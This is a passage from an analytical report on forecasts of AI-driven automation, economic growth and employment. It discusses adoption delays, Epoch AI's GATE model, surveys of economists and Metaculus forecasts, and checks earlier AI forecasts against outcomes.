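The curve approaches its ceiling but never reaches it, so a forecaster who uses it has to choose a percentage that counts as "full" automation. Going from 90% to 99% takes 2.4 ÷ k years, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 2.3 ÷ k. If the rise from 10% to 90% takes 20 years, each of these later steps adds more than a decade to the forecast.

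The ceiling matters even more. At the middle of Chen's range, AI can eventually do 60% of tasks and firms automate 80% of those, which permanently leaves just over half of all tasks to people. Chen is testing how a financial crisis might develop, not forecasting automation, and the 60% is weak evidence about the long run. It is based partly on a study of what the language models of 2023 could help with. It also accounts for laws that reserve some tasks for people, which are institutional friction rather than a limit on what machines can do. The 80% may reflect the same laws, so using both percentages could count them twice.

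Early data don't determine the ceiling. The share of US firms using AI in at least one business function rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in under a year. A curve with a ceiling of 100% and a k of about 0.5 fits both figures exactly, and so does one with a ceiling of 60% and a k of about 0.6.

### Waiting for the slowest sector

Work is fully automated only when the last sector adopts, and when there are many sectors, the last can take far longer than a typical one. Suppose, for example, that the economy has 20 equal sectors, and that machines become able to do all the work in every sector on the same day. Each sector then takes a random time to adopt them, averaging 10 years and independent of the other sectors' times. These times follow an exponential distribution, so a sector that hasn't yet adopted has the same chance of adopting in the next year however long it has already waited.

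The first of the 20 sectors adopts after half a year on average (10 ÷ 20). The wait for the next is slightly longer (10 ÷ 19), and so on. The first 18 waits add up to 21 years, by which time machines cover 90% of the economy. The last two sectors take another 5 and 10 years, so full coverage takes 36 years, although the average sector takes only 10.

| Assumption about the delays | Average years to 90% coverage | Average years to full coverage |
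|---|---|---|
| 20 sectors, independent delays | 21 | 36 |
| 100 sectors, independent delays | 23 | 52 |
| 20 sectors, half of the average delay shared | 15.5 | 23 |
| 20 sectors, all of the delay shared | 10 | 10 |
| 20 sectors, independent delays, one sector closed for good | 25.5 | never |

Dividing the same economy into 100 sectors instead of 20 delays full coverage by 16 years but 90% coverage by only about two. The number of sectors is partly an accounting choice, so a date that depends so heavily on it deserves little trust. This is a good reason to report the date for 90% coverage as well as the date for full coverage.

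In practice, delays are correlated because sectors often wait for the same thing. A chip shortage would delay both law firms and hospitals, and one new liability law could allow both to adopt. If half of the average delay comes from a shared cause, full coverage takes 23 years instead of 36. If all of it does, every sector adopts on the same day. A forecaster who assumes independent delays when the main obstacle is shared will predict a date for full automation that is much too late.

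If one legislature permanently reserves a single sector for people, full automation in the strict sense never happens, while 90% coverage is delayed by only about four and a half years. If each of the 20 sectors has an independent 5% chance of staying closed to automation, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. A forecast of full adoption would then have no median year, since the probability would never reach 50%. It could still give a median for 90% coverage and separately state the chance that full adoption never happens.

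### Dates that assume nobody slows AI down

Governments and companies could also slow AI development on purpose, which would delay the point at which full automation becomes feasible. The AI Futures Project had left it unclear whether its earlier dates allowed for this. In August 2026, it decided to forecast progress that goes as fast as is technically feasible. It considers such a date more informative than one that also depends on guesses about how likely various slowdowns are.

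The decision to leave out any allowance for a slowdown makes the new dates easier to interpret but harder to compare with the old ones. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. Kokotajlo's August median was November 2027. If his April date included some allowance for a slowdown, part of the seven-month difference comes from removing it. The project did not say which of its forecasters had made such an allowance.

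Comparisons with other groups need even more care. LEAP's experts assumed only that AGI would arrive before 2100, so their dates should include any slowdowns they expected. ESPAI's FAOL question also has no condition about slowdowns. Its HLMI question excludes major disruptions to science, and some respondents may have counted a government moratorium as one.

As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows AI down. The forecaster also sees a 40% chance of a deliberate slowdown, which would reduce the chance of arrival by 2030 to 10%. Without assuming that nobody slows AI down, the chance is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. A second forecaster with the same beliefs would answer 34% to an ordinary survey question, and a reader comparing 34% with 50% would wrongly conclude that the two forecasters disagree.

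A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdowns gives a date when AI companies could build the system, and other employers would take longer to start using it. An estimate of actual adoption must therefore include both the delay from slowdowns and the delay in adoption. A slowdown may shorten the adoption delay, which would partly offset the time it adds. For example, a government that held back development for three years could use the time to write licensing rules, and hospitals could then adopt the system sooner after it was built.

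### GATE and complementary tasks

Forecasters can also compare economic growth with and without friction. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the world economy that lets users switch several frictions on and off. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), divides the model into three parts:

- AI development: spending on chips and research increases effective compute. Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs disproportionately more, because the supply chain is hard to enlarge and a new chip factory takes about two years to build.
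- Automation: greater effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks. It also runs "digital workers", whose number is the available computing power divided by the amount needed to replace one person at a task.
- The economy: human and digital workers, together with buildings and machinery, produce output. Part of the output pays for more chips and research, which closes the loop.

In the model, an imaginary planner chooses how much the whole world invests to make people as well off as possible over the long run. At the default settings, AI can do 10% of tasks in 2025, a figure chosen partly to match spending on computing. It can do all of them with about 3 × 10³⁶ effective operations, close to the requirement in Davidson's original model. Even the default version includes some physical delay, because chips take time and money to make, but it has no institutional friction.

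What holds back growth in GATE is mainly that tasks are complementary, so more of one is worth little without more of the others. If AI lets architects design houses a hundred times faster while bricklayers work at their old pace, the number of finished houses hardly changes. Economists call this kind of drag a Baumol effect. GATE measures its strength with one number, ρ (rho), which is always negative and makes tasks harder to substitute for one another the further it falls below zero:

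combined labour = (average over all tasks of labour^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

The technical paper gives an example in which ρ is −0.5 and workers are spread evenly over all tasks. AI then supplies unlimited labour for a third of the tasks. An unlimited quantity raised to a negative power is zero, so the average falls to two-thirds, and combined labour rises to (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25 times its old level. Adding more AI to the same tasks cannot raise it further.

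The same formula gives the upper limits below. GATE's default for ρ is −0.65, and −5 is the strongest complementarity it lets users choose.

| Share of tasks with unlimited AI labour | ρ = −0.65, workers stay put | ρ = −0.65, workers move to the remaining tasks | ρ = −5, workers stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.8 times | 1.1 times |
| 90% | 35 times | 345 times | 1.6 times |

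At the default setting of −0.65, the brake is strong when AI does a third of tasks and weak by the time it does nine-tenths. At −5, it stays strong until AI does almost all tasks. Nobody has good evidence for the right value. Epoch AI took −0.65 from studies of how easily firms across the economy substitute one input for another, which may not describe substitution between tasks.

### Growth with and without the three frictions

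Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, compare the default version of GATE with one that has three frictions switched on.

- Spillovers: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, because competitors and the wider economy share it, so they invest less. In this test they act as if research were a tenth as effective as it is.
- Investor uncertainty: investors see a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
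- No movement of labour: people whose tasks AI takes over don't move to other tasks. This makes the remaining tasks a tighter bottleneck, as the table above shows.

In the default version, world output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks. With all three frictions on, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive at around full automation.

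These results are for different shares of tasks, and growth in GATE rises with the share. At an equal share, the frictions must therefore reduce growth by more than the eight percentage points between 20% and 12%. Potlogea and Ho had still expected a larger reduction, and concluded that growth accelerates more easily than they had thought. They contrast this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% in total to American output over ten years.

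However, two of these frictions, spillovers and uncertainty, reduce investment in AI, and the third concerns what displaced workers do next. None of them is a delay between feasibility and adoption, and GATE has no setting for a licensing board, a liability dispute or a hospital that takes a decade to reorganise. Growth persisting under these three frictions is therefore no evidence that it would persist under the delays of several decades that some forecasters expect.

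### The missing $25 trillion

GATE's results for its first years are implausible. In the default version, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. Actual investment was only approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The planner invests so much because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years is worth a huge investment.

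Adding spillovers barely changes the figure, and adding investor uncertainty too reduces it only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho suggest other explanations. Investors may expect governments to restrict AI or tax its profits, doubt that robots will be cheap enough, or find it hard to imagine such a large change. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho can't tell which explanation is right, but they take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI could do.

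The gap is at least as good a reason to doubt GATE. The technical paper allows for investors being wrong about the future, but a 25-fold difference from what people with money at stake did suggests that the model is missing something important. The gap also makes the model's dates less credible. GATE's default version has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely, and that growth would depend on chips that nobody bought in 2025 and 2026. The error has less effect on GATE's estimates of growth at a given level of automation, although heavy investment contributes to that growth too.

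In its documentation, Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and says the general patterns are more reliable than the numbers. Quoting "23% in 2027" as Epoch AI's forecast leaves out the conditions that the figure depends on.

### Criticism from both sides

Some of GATE's omissions make automation look too easy. It assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, so nobody has to build robots. It includes no shortage of training data and no law that reserves the work of judges or lawyers for people. It also leaves out delays in moving data between chips, which, according to the technical paper, may severely limit training runs somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ physical operations. This limit could matter because full automation in GATE needs a run of about 10³⁰ physical operations, even with the largest default gains from better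 algorithms and from letting AI think for longer.

Other omissions make growth look too slow. In GATE, AI invents only better chips and better AI, so a factory staffed by digital workers uses the same machinery as before. Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought it in effect ignored the possibility that AI would become much faster or more capable than people and so speed up research or the building of chip factories. GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median.

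The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin make the opposite criticism in their podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. They put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. World output can't rise by a quarter in a year unless the average worker's output does, and that average includes people who dig for ore by hand. Benzell tried the most pessimistic settings that GATE allows and still got 10% growth by 2030. If this is right, GATE's results seemed robust to Potlogea and Ho partly because its settings exclude a future in which growth stays normal.

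Their other main objection is that GATE uses the same ρ for every pair of tasks, which makes all tasks equally hard to substitute for one another. Benzell suspects that most pairs are easy to substitute and that a few indispensable tasks will hold back the rest, and therefore advises users to choose a strongly negative ρ. In the table of upper limits, lowering ρ from −0.65 to −5 cuts the gain from automating 90% of tasks from 35-fold to 1.6-fold if workers don't move to the remaining tasks.

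The economist Ben Golub, in a largely favourable review published by Epoch AI, objects that ρ never changes. AI that does routine work for experienced professionals makes them more valuable, but better AI may later supervise or replace them. Golub thinks that many of GATE's general results might not hold if ρ varied over time or between parts of the economy. This is more serious than an error in any one number, because Epoch AI asks readers to rely on the general results. GATE also leaves out new tasks that AI may create for people, such as taking part in trials of the drugs it develops. Each such task would postpone full automation, and Golub asks for a fuller discussion of what follows from the omission. He also suggests adding taxes and subsidies to the model.

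Benzell and Fradkin would add a setting for regulation, so that governments could see the effects of faster or slower adoption. These effects can be roughly estimated from the table of upper limits. At the default ρ, unlimited AI labour for 30% of tasks raises combined labour 2.5-fold if workers move. If buildings and machinery keep pace, output rises by as much. Output then grows by about 25% a year if employers take four years to put the AI to use, between 9% and 10% if they take ten, and less than 5% if they take twenty. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year.

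## Forecasting jobs and output on stated assumptions about AI

GATE calculates growth from settings its user chooses. Forecasters can also ask experts, but an answer such as "3% growth in 2050" mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the economy. Karger and colleagues separated the two by asking people to forecast the same economic figures under several stated assumptions about AI. *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicted that the results would remain the best available estimates for some time.

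### Three levels of AI in 2030

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited (3%) finished it, although the team paid them $100 an hour. After removing people who did not meet its criteria, the team had 69 economists, 27 staff of AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. It also questioned 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The economists were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the team's list of famous economists. Reweighting the answers by experience and region made little difference.

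Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030, which included the following:

| Scenario | Software | Physical work | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | AI can do nearly all freelance jobs that take five days | Robots do the dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can | 47% |
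| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers | Robots can help in any home or factory | 14% |

In the scenarios, AI counted as capable of a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people. Because the scenarios described AI's capabilities but not its adoption, respondents had to estimate how long regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work would delay its use.

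The other groups gave rapid progress similar probabilities, from 13% among superforecasters to 18% among the public. As in LEAP's earlier question, respondents were predicting which description a panel of experts would choose, so the 14% also depends on how they expected the panel to judge.

### Forecasts for 2050

The table gives each group's median forecasts, first with no condition and then assuming rapid progress. Growth is the yearly average for 2045 to 2049, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. "AI experts" combines the company staff and the policy researchers.

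| Group | Growth, no condition | Growth, rapid | Participation, no condition | Participation, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Most respondents expected considerable progress in AI but economic growth close to the American rate of 2.4% a year when the survey began. Even in the rapid case, the economists forecast growth of 3.5%, which is lower than the average of about 4.1% between 1951 and 1973. No group's median forecast was close to the 30% growth discussed in some of the literature on AI.

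Participation was 62% in February 2026, so the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario implies a fall of seven percentage points. Much of this would happen anyway as the population ages. To estimate AI's part, the team used the economists' forecast for the slow scenario, 59.2%, as a baseline. The rapid forecast is 4.2 points below that baseline, which is 60% of the fall, though the team describes it as roughly half. The US has about 270 million adults, so 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which the team rounds down to 10 million. The calculation assumes that AI has no effect on participation in the slow scenario, and that the two scenarios don't differ in other ways.

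Economists most often attributed their modest growth forecasts to slow and uneven adoption of AI. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Many also expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to offset some of AI's benefit, or shortages of energy and chips to limit it. When forecasting labour force participation, they weighed the jobs that AI would take against new jobs and retraining. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, the respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles to growth.

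In the rapid case, the economists also expected generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. People would still do more than a third of their work without it in 2050, two decades after machines had surpassed them at most tasks.

### Whether experts disagree about AI or about its effects

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how good AI will become. A survey that collects only overall forecasts can't test this. The invented example below shows why. Each pair of economists forecasts participation in 2050.

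| Economist | Chance of rapid progress | Participation if rapid | Participation if not | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10% | 50% | 60% | 59% |
| Emil | 50% | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Fay | 10% | 50% | 60% | 59% |
| Gus | 10% | 46% | 56% | 55% |

Dana's and Emil's overall forecasts differ by four points, and so do Fay's and Gus's. If all four assume rapid AI progress, Dana and Emil give the same forecast, so their disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. Fay and Gus still differ by four points under that assumption, so they disagree about the effects of AI.

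Real forecasters are also unsure of their own answers. Karger and colleagues therefore fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts, pooled the distributions, and divided the variance (a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread) into four parts:

| Source of the variance in economists' forecasts for 2050 | Growth | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome, given the scenario | 75% | 57% |
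| Disagreement about the outcome, given the scenario | 19% | 40% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance is uncertainty within each economist's own forecast. Of the disagreement between economists, nearly all concerns what AI would do to the economy. In percentage points of participation, the typical disagreement about effects is about 4.2 points, and the typical disagreement about AI progress is about 0.3. (These are the square roots of the two parts of the variance.)

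Disagreement about AI capabilities accounts for only 0.3% of the variance in the forecast of growth in 2030. A summary quoted by Marginal Revolution gives 5.2%, but that is roughly the total for both scenario rows, and almost all of it is each economist's own uncertainty.

That part is so small because rapid progress lowers the median participation forecast by only about three points. An economist at the lower quartile gives rapid progress a 7% chance, and one at the upper quartile gives it 20%, but this 13-point difference moves their overall forecasts less than half a point apart. Disagreement about AI could matter much more in a group whose members all expected rapid progress to transform the economy.

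### How far the result depends on the scenarios

The team asked for full ranges of outcomes only for rapid progress and with no scenario specified, so the decomposition had to treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario. Economists disagreed a great deal about how likely each of these two was, with the middle half giving slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%. The decomposition counts any resulting differences in their forecasts as disagreement about effects. This doesn't change the result much, because the median participation forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 2.2 points apart. A 43-point difference in probability would therefore separate two forecasts by about one point.

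Each scenario also combines several abilities, so two people who both assumed "rapid" progress may have pictured different levels of each. The team read the written explanations and found that respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. *Groupthink*, an online critique, accepts the study's mathematics but argues that the scenarios are too optimistic. If they are, "slow" had to cover everything from modest progress to none, which would again make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about its effects.

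The 2030 date is a bigger problem for the forecasts of 2050. Suppose two economists both consider rapid progress by 2030 very unlikely and think that participation would fall by ten points within a decade of machines surpassing people at most tasks. One expects such machines in 2035 and the other in 2060. Their forecasts for 2050 will differ by about ten points only because they disagree about when the machines will arrive, but the decomposition will attribute the whole difference to AI's effects. Many real disagreements could be like this, since LEAP's median expert put the middle half of the probability for AGI's arrival between 2039 and 2065.

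The rapid case provides a check because all respondents assume the same AI capabilities in 2030. A quarter of the economists still expected participation of 50% or less in 2050, and another quarter expected 60% or more, so economists disagree widely about what very capable AI would do. However, about four-fifths of the disagreement about effects on participation in 2050 comes from the combined slow and moderate scenario, which leaves the date of later progress open. The 40% in the table is therefore probably too high, and the 0.2% too low.

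Cunningham may also be right about the public debate, which includes AI developers who expect much faster progress than almost anyone in the sample. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add anything from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. Different assumptions about AI can easily produce a range that wide. In a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) ran three AI scenarios through the same economic model. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and the economy grows by 15% a year.

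LEAP repeated a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the original study, but the economic forecasts were nearly the same. Although the two surveys had different respondents, the comparison fits the finding that these forecasts depend little on the expected speed of AI progress.

### The Metaculus forecasts and official projections

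Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* publishes continuously updated forecasts of American employment. Anyone can contribute, and five professional forecasters with strong records must also explain their reasoning. Like Karger and colleagues, Metaculus asks for some forecasts on stated assumptions. The table gives the median forecasts, as of 5 December 2026, of the change in employment from 2025.

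| Assumption | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.9% | −2.2% |
| The economy keeps growing | −0.4% | −1.2% |
| AI stays at about its 2026 level | +0.9% | +0.7% |

For comparison, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth in employment of about 3% over a decade. Metaculus treats this as the likely outcome with little or no AI, which would make AI responsible for the whole gap of about five points in 2035. Its own forecasters imply a smaller effect. They expect employment to grow by only 0.7% if AI stops improving, so further progress in AI accounts for about three points. The other two or so may come from the AI already in use, or from a gloomier view of population or the economy. (These are rough figures, because 61 people answered the question without a condition and 48 answered the one about AI.)

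The forecasters are very unsure. The middle half of their combined forecast for 2035 runs from a fall of 11% to a rise of 4.5%, so the official projection lies well within it. The median for 2035 has also changed, from about −3% when Metaculus launched the hub to −4% in October 2026. The average forecast for the three most vulnerable occupations (software developers, financial specialists and sales representatives) has changed more, from a fall of 17% at the launch to a fall of just under 10% in December. Forecasters expect the number of registered nurses to grow by about 12% by 2035.

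One of the professionals, Patrick Molgaard, defends a forecast of slow decline with the example of photo processing workers, whose numbers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though their technology was already obsolete. Another, Ľuboš Saloky, expects employment to fall by about 11% by 2035, counting people who give up looking for work.

Counting jobs also misses changes in hours and productivity. The median forecast for the average working week in 2035 is 36.5 hours, compared with about 38 now. With 2.2% fewer people employed, total hours would fall by about 6%, nearly three times as much as employment. Forecasters also expect each hour of work to produce 27.5% more than in 2025. Together, these medians imply that output will grow by about 1.8% a year, so the Metaculus forecasters also expect a fairly ordinary economy.

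Official projections of participation differ even more from the economists' forecasts. According to Karger and colleagues, the Congressional Budget Office expects participation of 62.2% in 2050, which is three points higher than the economists expected even with slow AI progress. Using that figure as the baseline would put AI's effect in the rapid case at 7.2 points, or about 19 million people instead of 11 million. Anyone who quotes a number of jobs lost to AI therefore needs to state the baseline.

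### How Acemoglu gets a low estimate

At the bottom of the range is an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity. This is the part of economic growth that doesn't come from using more labour or capital. The core of the calculation is a multiplication:

gain in productivity = share of output from tasks that AI takes over × cost saving on those tasks

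As Karger and colleagues explain, Acemoglu considers most of the tasks exposed to today's AI to be of low value, too hard to automate reliably, or both, so the first factor, the share of output AI takes over, is small. If AI took over tasks worth 5% of output within ten years and made them 14% cheaper (round numbers chosen to match his result), productivity would rise by 0.7% in total, or 0.07 points a year. If it took over tasks worth 50% of output and halved their cost, the same formula would give 25%, or more than two points a year, although the formula is less accurate for such large changes.

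The low figure is therefore a forecast for a decade of limited AI, and it doesn't conflict with forecasts of fast growth after full automation. Other economists get higher figures even for limited AI. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel started from estimates of which tasks GPT-4 could do with suitable software, and got 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, 7 to 19 times the low figure.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's calculation assumes AI won't improve work that machines already do, and that its headline figure excludes any new tasks AI makes possible. The second omission is odd, because Acemoglu has studied new tasks in the same model and acknowledges that they can matter more than savings on existing ones. Both omissions lower the estimate, but it is harder to say by how much, because nobody can yet list the new tasks or estimate their value.

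### Whether 55% participation is plausible

It seems contradictory to expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work twenty years after machines can do most tasks better than people, at no greater cost. A reader commenting on Karger and colleagues' summary argued that economists picture AI speeding up existing work, whereas fleets of robots would let companies abandon workplaces, shifts and management layers designed around people. Formal models also give much faster growth than the economists' 3.5%. Jones and colleagues got 15% when AI does almost half of cognitive work, and Potlogea and Ho got 12% from GATE with AI able to do 40% of tasks, even after adding frictions.

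Economists mainly reply that adoption may take decades and that "weak links" in production hold back everything else, as complementary tasks do in GATE. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to weak links and cites a paper by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti. Their model suggests that AI will have raised output by only 4% by 2040, and that any explosion in growth might not be detectable until after 2100.

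The economists' forecasts imply that American output in 2050 would be 25% larger in the rapid case than in their unconditional forecast. GATE's formula for combined labour gives a rough estimate of the share of tasks that AI would have to take over to produce this gain, on top of any automation already in the unconditional forecast. The estimate assumes that AI labour is unlimited in those tasks and that buildings and machinery keep pace.

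| Strength of the weak links | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers stay put |
|---|---|---|
| GATE's default (ρ = −0.65) | 8% | 14% |
| Strongest setting (ρ = −5) | 17% | 67% |

Weak links can explain the forecast without slow adoption only in the bottom right-hand corner, where their effect is extremely strong and people don't change jobs. But the economists expect people to change jobs, with care and service work growing from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050 in the rapid case. Their forecast therefore implies that, twenty years after becoming able to do most tasks, machines will have taken over less than a fifth of tasks beyond those in the ordinary forecast. A shortage of chips or robots would raise these shares, but it would also be a reason for slow adoption.

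The forecast is therefore consistent only if the delay is long. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did in factories, 55% participation in 2050 is quite plausible. A forecaster who expects a five-year delay can't use the economists' figure, because machines would be doing most of the work long before 2050.

Judging by their other answers, the economists expect people's work to remain valuable. They forecast that workers would receive 45% of output in the rapid case, compared with 50% in their ordinary forecast. Since output would be 25% larger, total pay would still be about 13% higher, and fewer people would share it. Rising pay is much easier to explain if people do scarce work that machines depend on than if machines are used for nearly everything.

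Participation is a poor measure of automation because it doesn't reflect changes in the hours people work. *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* treats net job losses as a question about participation among people of prime working age, but notes that one could equally ask about hours or wages. If 55% of adults had jobs but worked half as many hours as today, participation would have fallen by seven percentage points, while total work per adult would have fallen by more than half.

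Some economists are more confident that models of explosive growth are unreliable than that their own forecasts are right. In *The Great Inflection*, a debate in Asterisk, one participant points out that ten years of 20% growth would compress about 90 years of ordinary progress into a decade, and doubts that growth models work so far outside historical experience. This criticism of the 12% and 15% figures is fair, but it also applies to the 3.5% figure. No economy has had machines that surpass people at most tasks, so past growth rates are a weak guide to growth in an economy that does. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too heavily on past data, which the survey displayed prominently beside each question.

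The economists' ranges allow for much larger effects. In the rapid case, their pooled forecast gives about a one-in-seven chance that participation will be below 45% in 2050, which would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

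## Checking earlier forecasts against events

Nobody can yet check a forecast of full automation in 2047. But forecasters who give such dates usually also make predictions for the next few years, based on the same beliefs about AI, and some of those can now be checked. The results show whether a group tends to expect AI progress too early or too late, and how far to trust its probabilities.

Some forecasts can be faulted without waiting for events, because they are inconsistent with each other. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The chance by 2100 can't be lower, because that period includes all the years up to 2070.

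### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, in 2022 superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' squared error is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' is 0.84. If AI had failed, the errors would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, so both groups would have done very well, with the superforecasters ahead by less than 0.01.

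Because the score squares the error, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Reporting 100% worsens the expected score to 0.30, and reporting 50% worsens it to 0.25.

Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives an average of 0.146 for a tournament on AI progress that Metaculus ran in 2019, which is much better than 0.25. But if only one event in twenty on a list happens, a forecaster who answers 5% every time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual questions.

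### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran over four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants worked in teams for part of the time, and the institute rewarded good explanations as well as accuracy. The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI achieved.

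| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much less progress than occurred. However, all four results reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The tournament also had few AI experts, and only nine of them answered its question about the date of advanced AI. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on tests such as MATH.

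Forecasters made the opposite mistake about two physical technologies for addressing climate change, expecting more progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. These two cases are weak evidence about robots, but they are a reason not to assume that every technology arrives earlier than forecast.

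Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but the typical individual did worse than two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but there was still no sign that the median beat the trend rule.

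### Predictions for 2025

A newer survey shows that people who expect rapid progress can get its speed about right. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected predictions for the end of that year from 421 people. Epoch AI analysed the results. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. As a group they were far more bullish than ESPAI's respondents, with half expecting HLMI by 2030.

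| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. This is a much better record than the 2022 tournament's, but the task was also easier because the forecasters had to look only a year ahead and some had already seen results from OpenAI's o3, which raised the starting score on FrontierMath to 24%.

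The forecasters did worse on questions about risk. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models in three areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that people who forecast benchmark scores well may not be as good at forecasting what the abilities make possible.

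### ESPAI's dated milestones

ESPAI has asked about 39 tasks and several occupations, so a writer could easily pick only the successes or only the failures. One way to avoid this is to check all five tasks and jobs with forecast dates of 2028 or earlier in the summaries of the 2016 and 2023 articles.

| Milestone | Survey | Year for a 50% chance | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2016 | 2024 | Met at about the expected time |
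| Writing a high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Met about three years early |
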